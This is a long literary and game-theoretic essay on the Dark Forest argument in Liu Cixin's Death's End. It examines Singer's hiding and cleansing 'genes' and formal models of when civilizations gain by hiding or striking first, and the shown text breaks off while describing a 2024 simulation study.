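# The hiding gene and the cleansing gene in Liu Cixin's Death's End

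## Singer's chapter and the Dark Forest argument behind it

*Death's End* (2010; English translation by Ken Liu, 2016) is a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It closes the trilogy *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, after *The Three-Body Problem* and *The Dark Forest* (2008). A late chapter is about an alien called Singer, whose job is to destroy inhabited star systems, and who thinks of two inherited dispositions. The hiding gene leads a civilization to conceal its existence and position, and the cleansing gene leads it to destroy any other civilization whose position becomes known. Both rest on the Dark Forest argument, the claim that every civilization should stay silent and destroy any other it detects.

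A civilization could hide without ever attacking others, or attack others while taking little trouble to hide, and a good reason to do one is not necessarily a good reason to do the other.

In the trilogy, humans make contact with Trisolaris, a planet in a nearby system of three suns, and the Trisolarans send an invasion fleet. Luo Ji, a sociologist and astronomer, halts the invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of Trisolaris to the galaxy, expecting that a third civilization would then destroy it. The broadcast would also reveal Earth's position. Cheng Xin, an engineer, later takes over responsibility for the threat, but she cannot bring herself to carry it out when the Trisolarans attack. The crews of two distant human ships send the broadcast instead. Someone then destroys one of the three suns, and humanity, expecting the same to happen to its own sun, moves into space cities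 in the shadow of the outer planets.

### The argument of *The Dark Forest*

Luo Ji's expectation comes from cosmic sociology, the trilogy's fictional science of how civilizations behave toward one another. Ye Wenjie, the astrophysicist who first made contact with Trisolaris, gives him its two axioms. The first, as Huang (2024) quotes it in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". The second is that civilizations never stop growing, although the universe holds only a fixed amount of matter.

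The first axiom is stronger than it sounds. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the argument, reads it as giving survival strict priority, so that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. The second axiom explains why civilizations come into conflict. If all of them grow and the amount of matter is fixed, one civilization's expansion must eventually reduce another's share.

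The two axioms create pressure toward conflict, but they don't by themselves give any civilization a reason to attack. *Dark Forest Theory* shows this with counterexamples. Two civilizations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace if they could verify each other's goodwill, or if some power enforced treaties between them. Peace could also hold if defence were much easier than attack, or if the two dealt with each other so often that the prospect of retaliation deterred both from betrayal. To conclude that civilizations will stay silent and destroy one another, Luo Ji needs two further ideas, which Ye Wenjie also gives him.

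One is the chain of suspicion. Suppose two civilizations learn of each other, and suppose both happen to be peaceful. The first cannot tell that the second is peaceful, because a hostile civilization would send the same greetings. Even if it guesses right, it cannot tell whether the second believes the same of it, and a frightened neighbour may shoot as readily as a wicked one. The second is in the same position, and knows that the first is, and so on without end. Luo Ji grants that people on Earth suspect one another too, but they share a biology and a planet and can usually talk before the regress goes far. Across light-years that remedy is gone. (Whether the regress really drives fear to certainty is a mathematical question, and it belongs with the case for striking.)

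The second idea, the technological explosion, means that it isn't safe to leave even a weak neighbour alone. Human beings acquired most of their technology in about three centuries, a very short time on the cosmic scale. An observer a few hundred light-years away sees a civilization as it was a few hundred years ago, and by the time the light arrives the primitive neighbour may have overtaken the observer. Keeping quiet doesn't make the observer safe, since the neighbour may leap ahead and find it anyway.

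*Dark Forest Theory* makes explicit two assumptions behind this step. The first is that the leaps have no upper limit. If they had one, a civilization that started far enough behind would stay harmless for as long as it mattered. The second is that a civilization that becomes able to destroy another also becomes willing to, which is needed to count every future power as a future threat. The idea of a technological explosion gives no reason for this second assumption.

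Luo Ji compares the universe to a dark forest, the image that gives the novel its title. Every civilization is an armed hunter moving through the trees as quietly as possible. A hunter who finds another living thing, however innocent it looks, can only open fire. In the words that Huang quotes, "any life that exposes its own existence will be swiftly wiped out". Luo Ji tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and he later learns that something has destroyed it. The test gives civilizations an excellent reason to hide, because it proves that at least one civilization shoots at exposed positions, but it does not establish whether shooting is wise for the one who does it.

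Outside the novels, the argument has attracted attention as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of other civilizations when we might expect many. In National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford lists it among the possible solutions, describing other civilizations that exist but all keep quiet to avoid being destroyed.

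### Singer at work

According to its heading, Singer's chapter takes place in the Orion Arm of the Milky Way, which also contains the Sun. SuperSummary's study guide to *Death's End* describes Singer as working in a "seed", a formation of ships that assesses star systems and eliminates those with other civilizations. His working principle is "Hide yourself well; cleanse well", and he answers to a superior called the Elder.

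Singer's first task is to judge positions. He looks for "sincere coordinates", which SuperSummary explains as star systems that are, or could become, real threats. His talent for finding them comes partly from empathy. In a passage Huang quotes, Singer's spirit "resonated with the spirit of the broadcaster, and felt its terror and anxiety". Huang counts this among Singer's humanlike traits. This empathy does not make him merciful, however. His next thought is that for all "low-entropy entities", his term for living things, "terror guaranteed existence".

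Singer notices the coordinates of Trisolaris. He decides to cleanse the system but finds that another civilization has already destroyed one of its three stars. He soon understands why the strike came so quickly. The Trisolarans had been using a defence called "slow fog", which showed that they were advanced enough to want to hide and therefore plainly dangerous. Singer then studies the messages Trisolaris had exchanged with its neighbour, Earth, which still exists and is making no effort to hide. He decides to cleanse the Solar System too, because a civilization that will not hide may become dangerous by expanding.

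Oddly, Singer judges Trisolaris a threat because it knows how to hide, but also judges Earth a threat even though it makes no effort to. Hiding therefore protects a civilization only by preventing discovery. Once Singer has found a world, its habit of hiding does not count as a sign of good character and cannot save it.

The usual weapon for cleansing is a photoid. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Violent Acts of Alien Intelligences* describes such a weapon as a small projectile, moving at close to the speed of light, that destroys a star on impact. Singer judges that a photoid fired into the Sun would leave parts of the solar system intact. The humans are relying on this to survive, since the outer planets are supposed to shield their cities from the blast. Singer asks the Elder for a dual-vector foil instead, and the Elder agrees.

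The foil reaches the Solar System looking like a slip of paper. It drifts through solid objects without touching them, and the crew of the ship sent to meet it keep it hovering in their laboratory as a curiosity. Then it disappears, and the space around it begins to collapse from three dimensions into two. Everything nearby falls into the resulting plane and is flattened, including people, planets and finally the Sun. Only a ship travelling at the speed of light can escape, and humanity has stopped its research into such ships. But secret work has produced one, and Cheng Xin and a companion escape in it.

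Singer does all this without hatred. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay calls cleansing in the trilogy casual, anonymous and economical, and his chapter fits that description, since it shows a functionary picking a tool and getting it approved. Living things maintain their internal order against decay, and Singer regards this as "meaning, the highest meaning, higher than enjoyment"; looking for any meaning above it seems pointless to him. On his "tower of values", in a line that SuperSummary quotes, "survival ranked above all", and a threatened creature can only "pick the lesser of two evils". He therefore sees cleansing as a lesser evil rather than a good, and thinks every other civilization would choose it in his place.

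After launching the foil, Singer asks the Elder whether their people's war with a "fringe world" has collapsed their home world into two dimensions. The Elder does not answer, and SuperSummary takes the silence as a yes.

### What the word "gene" changes

Luo Ji reaches the doctrine by reasoning, so anyone who rejects one of his steps can drop the conclusion. Singer has it as an instinct, which remains because those who lacked it died. Will Peyton, a critic whom Huang quotes, had already observed that the argument starts from "Euclidean premises" while its ethical character is "implicitly Darwinian". The word "gene" makes the Darwinian part explicit.

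In this version of the argument, some civilizations tend to hide and others don't. The conspicuous ones die more often, so eventually most of those left in the galaxy are quiet. Fear keeps them hidden, so they don't need to deduce the danger, as Luo Ji does, or reason at all.

The change makes the doctrine harder to argue with but also weakens it. Selection can explain why a disposition is common without showing that it is wise, let alone right, and a habit that kept a lineage alive under old conditions may ruin it under new ones. Selection also requires that civilizations differ in the trait, pass it on, and last or multiply at different rates because of it. Hiding easily meets the last requirement, since those who are found die. It is less clear that striking does, because the civilization that strikes uses its own resources and takes on any risk, while the victim's quiet neighbours are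 equally rid of it.

Liu's own plot also fits the gene metaphor poorly. In *The Dark Forest* a single Trisolaran probe nearly wipes out the human fleet, and the crews of the surviving ships, adrift and short of supplies, kill one another for what there is. An officer later testifies that on board one of these ships "it takes only five minutes to reach totalitarianism". The crews have inherited nothing that their relatives on Earth lack, and their circumstances are enough to turn them into hunters within a lifetime.

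Liu also uses genes to explain why Cheng Xin fails to send the broadcast. "This wasn't a decision born of thought, but buried deep in her genes", he writes in a passage that SuperSummary quotes, and he traces those genes back four billion years. The same long history of survival that is supposed to have made Singer a killer has made Cheng Xin unable to kill, so an appeal to inheritance does not by itself establish which behaviour a civilization has inherited.

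Members of the same civilization also differ in character in these books, so even if a civilization carries a gene for some trait, some of its members evidently lack it. In the first volume, a Trisolaran listener, alone on his night shift, longs to find other civilizations, just as Ye Wenjie did on Earth. He protests to his ruler that their society has given up literature, art and even talk of love for the sake of survival.

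### Ruined space and missing matter

Singer's question to the Elder prepares the reader for what Cheng Xin learns near the end of the book. Guan Yifan, a scientist who left the Solar System long before a strike destroyed it, tells her that such strikes are trifles. In the great interstellar wars, civilizations have used the laws of physics as weapons, and according to SuperSummary they have been collapsing the universe from ten dimensions to two. These wars caused the damaged state of space that humans had thought was natural.

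The Dark Forest argument considers only what a strike does to the attacker, which uses up a weapon, and to the target, which dies. A foil also harms everyone else who uses space, including the attacker's descendants. Each strike may still look like a small loss to the civilization that launches it. If they all reason this way, the cleansing gene that keeps each of them alive uses up the universe they live in.

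Luo Ji's argument leaves out one form of hiding. A civilization can enclose itself in a black domain, a region in which light travels so slowly that nothing inside can ever leave. The enclosure protects its inhabitants from attack but confines them permanently. It also proves to any observer that they are harmless, because they cannot reach anyone. The observer does not have to believe in their good intentions, so the chain of suspicion does not arise. A human colony called World III encloses itself this way when its people come to think that their position is known, whereas in the Solar System the plan never gets beyond early research.

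Guan Yifan also denies that every civilization is a hunter. In the conversation Huang quotes, he tells Cheng Xin that the universe holds pacifists, philanthropists and civilizations devoted only to art and beauty, but that they are not the mainstream and "cannot change the direction of the universe". If Guan is right, Singer is wrong to suppose that all others would choose as he does, though those he meets are still likely to be hunters.

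The last complication concerns the second axiom, which holds that the total matter in the universe is constant. Some advanced civilizations have reduced that total by moving matter from the main universe into private miniature universes, where they hope to wait out its collapse and emerge after its rebirth. Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan are living in one when a message arrives in more than a million languages. Its senders, the Returners, explain that the main universe has lost too much mass, and that unless the owners of the miniature universes return it, the main universe will expand forever and everything in it will die. Each civilization would have to make this sacrifice without knowing whether the others will. The Returners also broadcast their appeal to everyone, the one act that the hunters' rule forbids.

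The two humans almost fully comply. They return the soil, the house and the equipment, but leave behind a small computer holding the memory of Earth and Trisolaris and a glass sphere with a few fish in it. Liu does not reveal whether enough of the others return their share.

### Liu's comments and Zhang's criticism

Liu, a former engineer who once wrote a small computer simulation of competing civilizations, has described the trilogy as a kind of experiment. Huang reports that in the Chinese postscript to *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu says its purpose is to find out how a moral human civilization could survive in a universe without morality. He was also reacting against the Chinese science fiction of the 1980s, in which kindly aliens guided a lost humanity. He remarks that the saying that people are born good is doubtful even among humans, and must be more doubtful in space. In a later essay,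 he writes that science fiction can take any real-world evil and imagine a world in which it is justified, and that good and evil in such stories have meaning only within the story's own world.

*The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival* (Zhang, 2024) examines how people in Chinese online debate use the trilogy's theories and characters to illustrate authoritarian, conservative and misogynistic politics, and to interpret relations between states. Zhang argues that the trilogy allows these uses through a "totalising and reductive dualism", which places morality, democracy and femininity on the side of destruction, and reason, autocracy and masculinity on the side of survival. The threat that divides the two sides never ends, which makes it very useful to anyone who wants emergency powers.

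Such readers can point to much in the plot. Cheng Xin twice acts to spare lives, and both decisions end in catastrophe. She holds back the broadcast, and later she orders the ruthless Thomas Wade to give up an armed standoff over his light-speed engines. Berard (2018), in *The Dark Forest and Its Discontents*, concludes that the book's basic conflict is one of gender essentialism, with Cheng Xin's compassion set against the hard logic of men and the cosmos. The scholar Mingwei Song, whom Huang cites, compares the Dark Forest principle to the social Darwinism that Chinese intellectuals took up in the late nineteenth century as a law of nature.

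In the book's defence, Berard also notes that Liu does not condemn Cheng Xin. Other survivors tell her that nobody could have known the right choice, and Guan Yifan says humanity chose her because it wanted to treat life with love. Liu does not make putting survival first attractive either. The Trisolaran listener describes from the inside a society that has sacrificed everything to survive, and that society loses its planet decades before humanity loses the Solar System.

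This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the novel recommends autocracy, but a weaker one to Zhang, who writes about what readers do with the story. The story does make the ruthless characters right about the danger. A better reply to those readers is that the Dark Forest argument does not fit governments on Earth, which can reach each other in seconds, inspect each other's weapons and expect to deal with each other for generations. These conditions are close to those under which *Dark Forest Theory* finds that two powers can accept both of Luo Ji's axioms and still keep the peace.

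## Hiding: when a civilization gains by staying silent

Changkun Ou published *Dark Forest Theory*, the formal reconstruction of Luo Ji's argument, as a blog post in April 2026 and revised it that September. Ou treats hiding and striking as separate decisions and works out when each benefits a civilization. Ou also wrote the formal claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The check guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Ou acknowledges that no proof can show that the assumptions fit a real universe.

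### The hiding condition

Ou's model begins with three quantities. The extinction loss, M, measures how bad a civilization's own destruction would be for it, on the same scale as its other gains and losses. The strike success, q, is the probability that an attack destroys its target. The base threat, π, is the probability that another civilization will strike regardless of what the first one does.

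The base threat combines two dangers. One is p, the chance that the other side is hostile now. The other is γ, the chance that a side which is not hostile now becomes a deadly threat before anyone can check on it again. The other side is harmless only if it avoids both, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − γ), so

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ).

If p and γ are both 0.05, for instance, π is just under 0.1.

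γ depends partly on how much can happen between observations of a neighbour. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider the extreme case of a civilization living on ships so close to the speed of light that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than outside. The three centuries in which humans acquired most of their technology would last eleven days on such a ship. They think this civilization would have a strong motive for dark forest behaviour because rivals could appear so quickly and its ships are fragile.

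Now take a civilization that nobody has found yet. It can reveal itself and gain B, the benefits of open contact, or it can hide and pay C, the cost of keeping quiet. Four probabilities matter to the choice:

- λR is the chance that others detect it if it reveals itself.
- λH is the chance that others detect it if it hides.
- ρD is the chance that it dies once others have detected it.
- ρ0 is the chance that it dies while it remains undetected.

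If it reveals itself, its total risk of death is λRρD + (1 − λR)ρ0. The first term covers the case in which someone detects it, and the second the case in which nobody does. Multiplying the risk by M turns it into an expected loss. The same steps with λH give the risk of hiding, so the two choices are worth

revealing: −[λRρD + (1 − λR)ρ0]M + B

hiding: −[λHρD + (1 − λH)ρ0]M − C.

Subtracting one line from the other shows that hiding is better exactly when

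(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C.

The first bracket is how much hiding lowers the chance of detection, and the second is the extra danger that detection brings. The product of the two brackets and M is the expected loss that hiding avoids. The right side includes the contact that hiding gives up and the effort it takes.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that others detect a civilization with probability 0.5 if it reveals itself and 0.1 if it hides, that π is 0.1 and q is 0.7, and that an undetected civilization runs no risk. Even if no civilization outside the base threat attacks, a detected one dies with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The risk of extinction is then 3.5% if it reveals itself and 0.7% if it hides. The difference is 0.028, so hiding is the better choice once M is more than about 36 times B + C.

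If π falls to 0.001, the multiple rises to about 3,600. If π stays at 0.1 but hiding lowers the chance of detection only from 0.5 to 0.49, the multiple is about 1,400. A civilization that dreads extinction enough will still hide in both cases. But hiding makes sense only if there is some threat and hiding lowers the chance of detection. If nobody is hostile, detection does no harm, and Ou proves that revealing is better. If hiding does not lower the chance of detection, a civilization loses C and gains nothing.

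The argument for hiding doesn't depend on the chain of suspicion or require that strikes usually succeed. It doesn't even need the doubtful assumption that a civilization able to destroy others becomes willing to do so, because when γ is zero, a few civilizations that are already hostile are enough. Ou also shows that if hiding is better with a given number of potential attackers, it is still better with more.

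The condition requires a larger M than the survival axiom guarantees. Ou proves that an M just over twice the largest possible size of the other gains is enough to represent the axiom, but in the example, hiding may require a far larger M. A civilization can therefore satisfy the axiom and still accept a small risk of extinction for the sake of contact. The case for hiding also depends on the assumption that M is very large, which Ou states openly.

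Astronomers have had the same dispute about sending real messages into space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of signs of technology that might be visible from afar, repeats the game-theoretic advice to stay undetected, which assumes that the danger of annihilation outweighs the possible gains. It also reports Douglas Vakoch's argument that we should send messages because others may be waiting for us to speak first, in which case B would be larger than it looks.

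A low chance of being heard is a poor reason to dismiss the danger of sending a message. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) that a message nobody receives is wasted anyway. A sender should therefore ask how likely harm is if someone does receive it, which is close to asking about ρD.

### How dark the forest is

In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith objects that civilizations could not stay hidden. Space is mostly transparent, so a hunter doesn't have to wait for a radio message. It can build large telescopes, use its sun's gravity as a lens to make out mountains and oceans on distant planets, or send probes. The most advanced civilizations could inspect every star and destroy whatever they found.

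Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away humanity's present or planned instruments could detect humanity's own technology.

| Sign of technology | Greatest distance, in light-years |
|---|---|
| Radar aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
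| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. An observer there with our instruments would fall just short of detecting our phone networks and far short of detecting our cities. The radar signals carry furthest, but people switch the radars on deliberately and point them in one direction at a time. With the radars off, such an observer could detect us from at most 65 light-years away, rather than 12,000. Hiding could therefore make a large difference against observers like us, but people show no sign of trying. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute told National Geographic that nobody has given "the slightest thought" to turning off the radars.

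Life is harder to conceal than technology. *Prospects for Detecting Signs of Life on Exoplanets in the JWST Era* (2025) notes that a distant astronomer could take the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, about 20% of the total, as a strong indication of life. Searching for oxygen would miss many inhabited planets, since Earth's own air held at most a trace of it for much of the time the planet has had life. In *Detectability of Atmospheric Biosignatures in Earth Analogs with Varying Surface Boundary Conditions*, Pradhan, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) simulated planets like Earth 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years) away and concluded that two proposed space telescopes could feasibly characterize their atmospheres. If its enemies attacked every world with oxygen, a civilization on such a planet could not hide by staying silent on the radio.

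Smith is therefore right that concealment cannot be perfect. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) assumes that anything capable of acting is always detectable, because it takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero. But Dam adds that it may still go undetected, and the hiding condition requires only that silence make detection less likely. Hiding stops being worthwhile only when the hunters examine every star so thoroughly that they find quiet worlds about as often as noisy ones.

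In *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Beatriz Gato-Rivera conjectures that advanced civilizations also camouflage their planets and feed outside observers distorted data, because aggressive civilizations exist. If true, this would answer Smith, but no observations so far support it.

Smith also asks who would do the exterminating if everyone is hiding. Kent sees a similar difficulty, since a noisy civilization could keep broadcasting safely if fear of exposure deterred every predator. He replies that the contradiction arises only if every signal is certain to bring destruction. In a more plausible galaxy, some species attack anything conspicuous, some watch for a long time first, and others never attack. The hiding condition needs only a few of the first kind, and they can hide too, as Singer's people do.

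Smith is closer to Ou on this point than his title suggests. He says that hiding from one or more exterminators makes a lot of sense, and he mainly disputes the idea that every civilization should become an exterminator.

### Whether a whole civilization can keep quiet

Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist and folklorist, doubts that a civilization would act as a single agent. She told National Geographic that it would contain groups that differ in aggression, curiosity and reclusiveness, and that one group sending a greeting would be enough to reveal the civilization. In Ou's terms, a minority that sends signals raises λH towards λR, so the quiet majority bears the burden of hiding for little benefit.

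Human history supports her view. In 1974 astronomers beamed a message from the Arecibo radio telescope towards a star cluster. The Nobel laureate Martin Ryle protested and lobbied the International Astronomical Union to condemn it, but other groups later sent the "Cosmic Call" messages to stars between 30 and 75 light-years away. In *Death's End*, too, the crews of two ships send the broadcast that Cheng Xin withheld.

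The best reply is that a civilization can hide without deciding to. In 2005, before Liu's trilogy appeared, Kent wrote an article describing nearly the same selection process as the one behind Singer's hiding gene, though he didn't post it until 2011. Some survivors might be prudent. Others might lack interest in advertising themselves, or take a form that nobody recognizes as life.

Selection can explain why the remaining civilizations are quiet, but it does not help a divided civilization stay quiet. Selection would have to destroy divided civilizations before they spread or became visible to us, and Kent admits that this is not obviously the most likely outcome. McTier's objection therefore weakens the claim that everyone is hiding more than it weakens the advice to hide. A single short message in one direction raises the chance of detection less than a permanent beacon would, so the majority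 may still gain something by staying silent.

Kent argues that a civilization which wants to stay hidden may decide to destroy a conspicuous neighbour, because the neighbour draws predators into the area. The hiding gene could thus produce the behaviour of the cleansing gene, even when the victim itself poses no threat, although Kent notes that such an attack is hard to carry out without becoming conspicuous.

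### Hiding against growth

Liu's second axiom assumes that civilizations grow, and growth makes them easier to see. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) lists pollution as one sign that an observer might detect on Earth today, and light reflected from vast areas of solar panels as one that might appear later. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dark forest theories* argues that stray radio waves soon fade into the background, but that humanity will probably eventually build something very visible, such as a Dyson swarm, a cloud of structures that collect a star's energy.

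A civilization that puts survival first should then stop growing once further growth would expose it. Kent applies this to humanity, suggesting that there may be limits to the territory we can safely colonize, and that we might consider how to live almost indefinitely on the solar system's resources. C could be very high, since it would have to include all the expansion the civilization gives up. By staying in one place, the civilization would also remain vulnerable to any natural disaster that could destroy its home.

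The best defence of hiding is that it does not depend on the growth axiom. Ou notes that finite resources never enter the formal model, and the hiding condition applies equally to a civilization that has no wish to expand. If M is large enough, hiding is worthwhile even when C is very large. But this defence weakens another part of the Dark Forest argument, because civilizations that limit their growth to hide have less reason to fight over matter.

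### What a silent sky can show

A galaxy full of hidden civilizations would look silent to us, but so would one where life hardly ever begins or where civilizations soon destroy themselves. Silence is about equally likely in each case, so it gives us little reason to prefer one explanation. Ian Crawford, quoted in National Geographic, says we can infer from the Fermi paradox only that civilizations are rare, not why. But they need not be rare if many are hiding. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) notes that extraterrestrials who hid from us, perhaps among the asteroids, might make no more difference to us than if they did not exist.

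The silence is also less complete than it seems. Sheikh and colleagues point out that many searches could have detected only transmitters far more powerful than any humans have built. Finding no signals in these searches is evidence against civilizations with such powerful transmitters in the places they covered, but hardly any evidence against civilizations like ours.

Humanity's survival is better evidence. Smith argues that if powerful civilizations were watching every star and destroying what they found, a backward and careless species like ours should already be dead. Our radio signals give this argument little support, because they have been travelling for little more than a century and have reached few stars. Earth's oxygen gives it more, because it was detectable long before humans existed. Our survival despite that suggests that no one nearby destroys every planet with life, though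 there could still be hunters who wait for signs of technology. The evidence is also biased, because only a species that had escaped destruction could consider it.

Hunters that destroy all life come from an older idea, the berserker hypothesis, named after Fred Saberhagen's stories about machines that exterminate living things. It holds that self-replicating probes have spread through the galaxy killing civilizations. The astronomer David Brin discussed it in 1983 as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox. Under this hypothesis the sky is silent because civilizations are dead, whereas in the dark forest many may still be alive and keeping quiet. It also doesn't require most civilizations to find killing rational, because one civilization building the probes once would be enough.

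Whether hiding helps against such probes depends on how they choose their targets. If they visit every star in turn, an undetected civilization is in almost as much danger as a detected one. The second bracket of the hiding condition is then close to zero, and silence is hardly worth what a civilization gives up for it. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong concluded in 2013 that even slowly multiplying probes of this kind would very probably have reached and destroyed humanity by now. If the probes go only where they detect technology, silence protects a civilization just as it does in Liu's forest, even if no one else would ever strike first.

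## Cleansing: when striking first is the safer choice

A civilization that finds another has to decide whether to destroy it. Since Luo Ji's two axioms don't settle the question, *Dark Forest Theory* adds five conditions.

- No enforcer: no higher power punishes civilizations that break agreements.
- Unverifiable intentions: friendly and hostile civilizations can send the same messages.
- Light-speed delay: an exchange of messages takes years or millennia.
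- Technological explosion: a weak neighbour may become deadly before anyone can check on it again.
- First-mover advantage: striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival.

Four of these rule out the peaceful exceptions to the axioms: an enforcer, proof of goodwill, frequent dealings and strong defence. Technological explosion rules out one more, in which there would be no danger to prevent because growth was slow and predictable and nobody started out hostile.

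Whether delay prevents deterrence depends on how patient civilizations are as well as how far apart they are. Suppose a round of peace is worth 3 to each side, a round of mutual attack is worth 1, and attacking a side that holds back is worth 5. By Ou's formula, the threat of endless retaliation keeps the peace if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one, since (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A civilization that discounts the future by 1% a year can therefore keep the peace with neighbours up to about 35 light-years away. At 0.01% a year, the distance is about 3,500 light-years. The threat works only if the victim survives to carry it out.

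### The strike threshold

Now suppose that two civilizations have found each other, and each can wait or strike first. A strike by either side succeeds with probability q and costs K. Let r be the chance that the other side strikes. A civilization that waits dies with probability rq. One that attacks is safe if its strike succeeds. If the strike fails, which has probability 1 − q, the target learns who fired and strikes back, again succeeding with probability q. With M as the extinction loss, the two choices are worth

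waiting: −rqM

attacking: −(1 − q)qM − K.

Attacking is better exactly when r is greater than

r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

M matters much less here than for hiding. Both choices risk extinction, so a larger M makes both worse. Raising M shrinks only the last term, and the threshold never falls below 1 − q. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, even a civilization that fears extinction above all else has no reason to attack a neighbour whose chance of attacking is below 30%.

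The table shows a civilization's risk of death when the base threat π is 0.1 and K is negligible.

| Strike success, q | If it attacks | If it waits and only hostile civilizations strike (r = 0.1) | If it waits and half of the others strike too (r = 0.55) | If it waits and everyone strikes (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% | 7% | 38.5% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 4% | 22% | 40% |

When q is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. Waiting is safer if peaceful civilizations hold back, and attacking is safer if they strike. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both equilibria, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, so each should go for the stag only if the other will.

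Mutual restraint is better for both sides, but attacking is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when a peaceful neighbour is equally likely to attack or hold back. The chance of being attacked is then (1 + π)/2, or 0.55, which is above the threshold. If K is negligible, attacking is risk-dominant whenever q is greater than (1 − π)/2, here 0.45. When q is 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6 and restraint becomes narrowly risk-dominant. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium because a civilization that is certain it will be attacked still does better by striking first.

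If q is above 0.9 in this example, the hostile civilizations alone are enough to raise r above the threshold, and restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Liu's weapons seem to put q in this range. But q has to account for survivors who can retaliate, and some humans survive the strike on the Solar System.

Under the same payoffs, an enforcer could remove the advantage of striking first by adding q² to the attacker's risk, because waiting never carries a risk above q and attacking carries a risk of q − q². When q is 0.7, the added risk is 49 percentage points, so the enforcer could miss half of all attackers and still deter attacks.

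The line for attacking leaves out r, which assumes that a successful strike always arrives before the target has launched its own. Between stars, two strikes could pass each other, and destroying the sender would not stop a weapon already in flight. So r should count only the attacks that a strike can still prevent. The light-speed delay that makes neighbours hard to trust therefore also makes striking them less useful.

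### Where the chain of suspicion stops

It is tempting to write the chain of suspicion as a formula. The fear starts at π. At each further step, a civilization supposes that peaceful neighbours will strike with a probability equal to the fear reached so far. After n steps, the fear is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ⁺¹,

which approaches certainty for any π above zero. If π is 0.1, it passes 99% at the 43rd step. Ou's first version of the argument drew this conclusion, and the revision of September 2026 withdrew it.

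The algebra is correct, but the formula treats the level of fear as the share of peaceful civilizations that would act on it. It assumes that 1% of them would strike when fear is at 1%, 2% when it is at 2%, and so on. Some peaceful civilizations must therefore be willing to kill with almost no provocation, which neither the axioms nor the five conditions imply.

The corrected step replaces that assumption with F(r), the share of peaceful civilizations that would strike if they put the chance of being attacked at r:

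next r = π + (1 − π)F(r).

If every peaceful civilization has a threshold of 0.3 and π is 0.1, none of them strikes and the fear, r, stays at 0.1. If the threshold is 0.05, they all strike at once and r rises to 1. When thresholds differ, the strikes may or may not spread to everyone. Suppose a fifth of the peaceful civilizations have a threshold of 0.05 and the rest 0.3. The first group strikes, which raises r to 0.28, still too low for the rest to strike. If the first group is a quarter of the peaceful civilizations, r reaches 0.325 and the rest strike too.

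Doubt about the exact value of q can still lead peaceful civilizations to attack. Ou proves a version of a result by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, in which each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of q. With π at 0.1, a civilization whose estimate is above 0.9 strikes whatever it expects of peaceful neighbours. One whose estimate is just below 0.9 thinks its neighbour's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it sees about an even chance that a peaceful neighbour will strike, and it strikes too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates down to 0.45, where an even chance of being attacked is no longer enough reason to strike. This is why risk dominance matters, although its definition may look arbitrary.

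This second chain needs only small doubts about weapons, but it can start only if civilizations think strikes might be reliable enough to make attacking right whatever a peaceful neighbour does. If everyone knew that q was 0.7, they could still settle on restraint.

### The Hobbesian trap

An attack made out of fear of being attacked is called a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government. Hobbes thought people could escape by setting up a sovereign, which distant civilizations cannot easily do. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (another name for the stag hunt) notes that always attacking first isn't necessarily rational even without a government, because it exposes the attacker to violence from those who defend themselves.

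Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply the trap to first contact. They doubt that humans could translate a message from a species that shares no culture or context with them. According to Dam, they start with a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and argue that humanity and an alien civilization would be in a similar position because they couldn't communicate. Attacking first would then be humanity's risk-dominant strategy, though they add that it "might be premature" to conclude that we ought to attack first.

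The disagreement with Ou is smaller than it appears. Striking can be risk-dominant in both models, but in Ou's this depends on how often strikes succeed, whereas the Cold War game starts with payoffs that already favour war. Better translation would not solve the problem in Ou's model, because civilizations may understand a promise perfectly and still have no reason to believe it. Jebari returned to the subject in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024), which, as Dam quotes it, accepts that the two sides would avoid the trap if each assumed that the other was unlikely to attack, which is the restraint equilibrium.

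In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilizations whose technology grows at different speeds. Each knows where the other is. On its turn, a civilization can attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack on a weaker civilization within range always destroys it. Being destroyed lowers a civilization's payoff by 1, and attacking lowers it by a separate amount, which Kuusela and Roy interpret mainly as a moral penalty. A civilization at the first level of reasoning assumes that the other acts at random, and one at the second level assumes that the other is reasoning at the first level.

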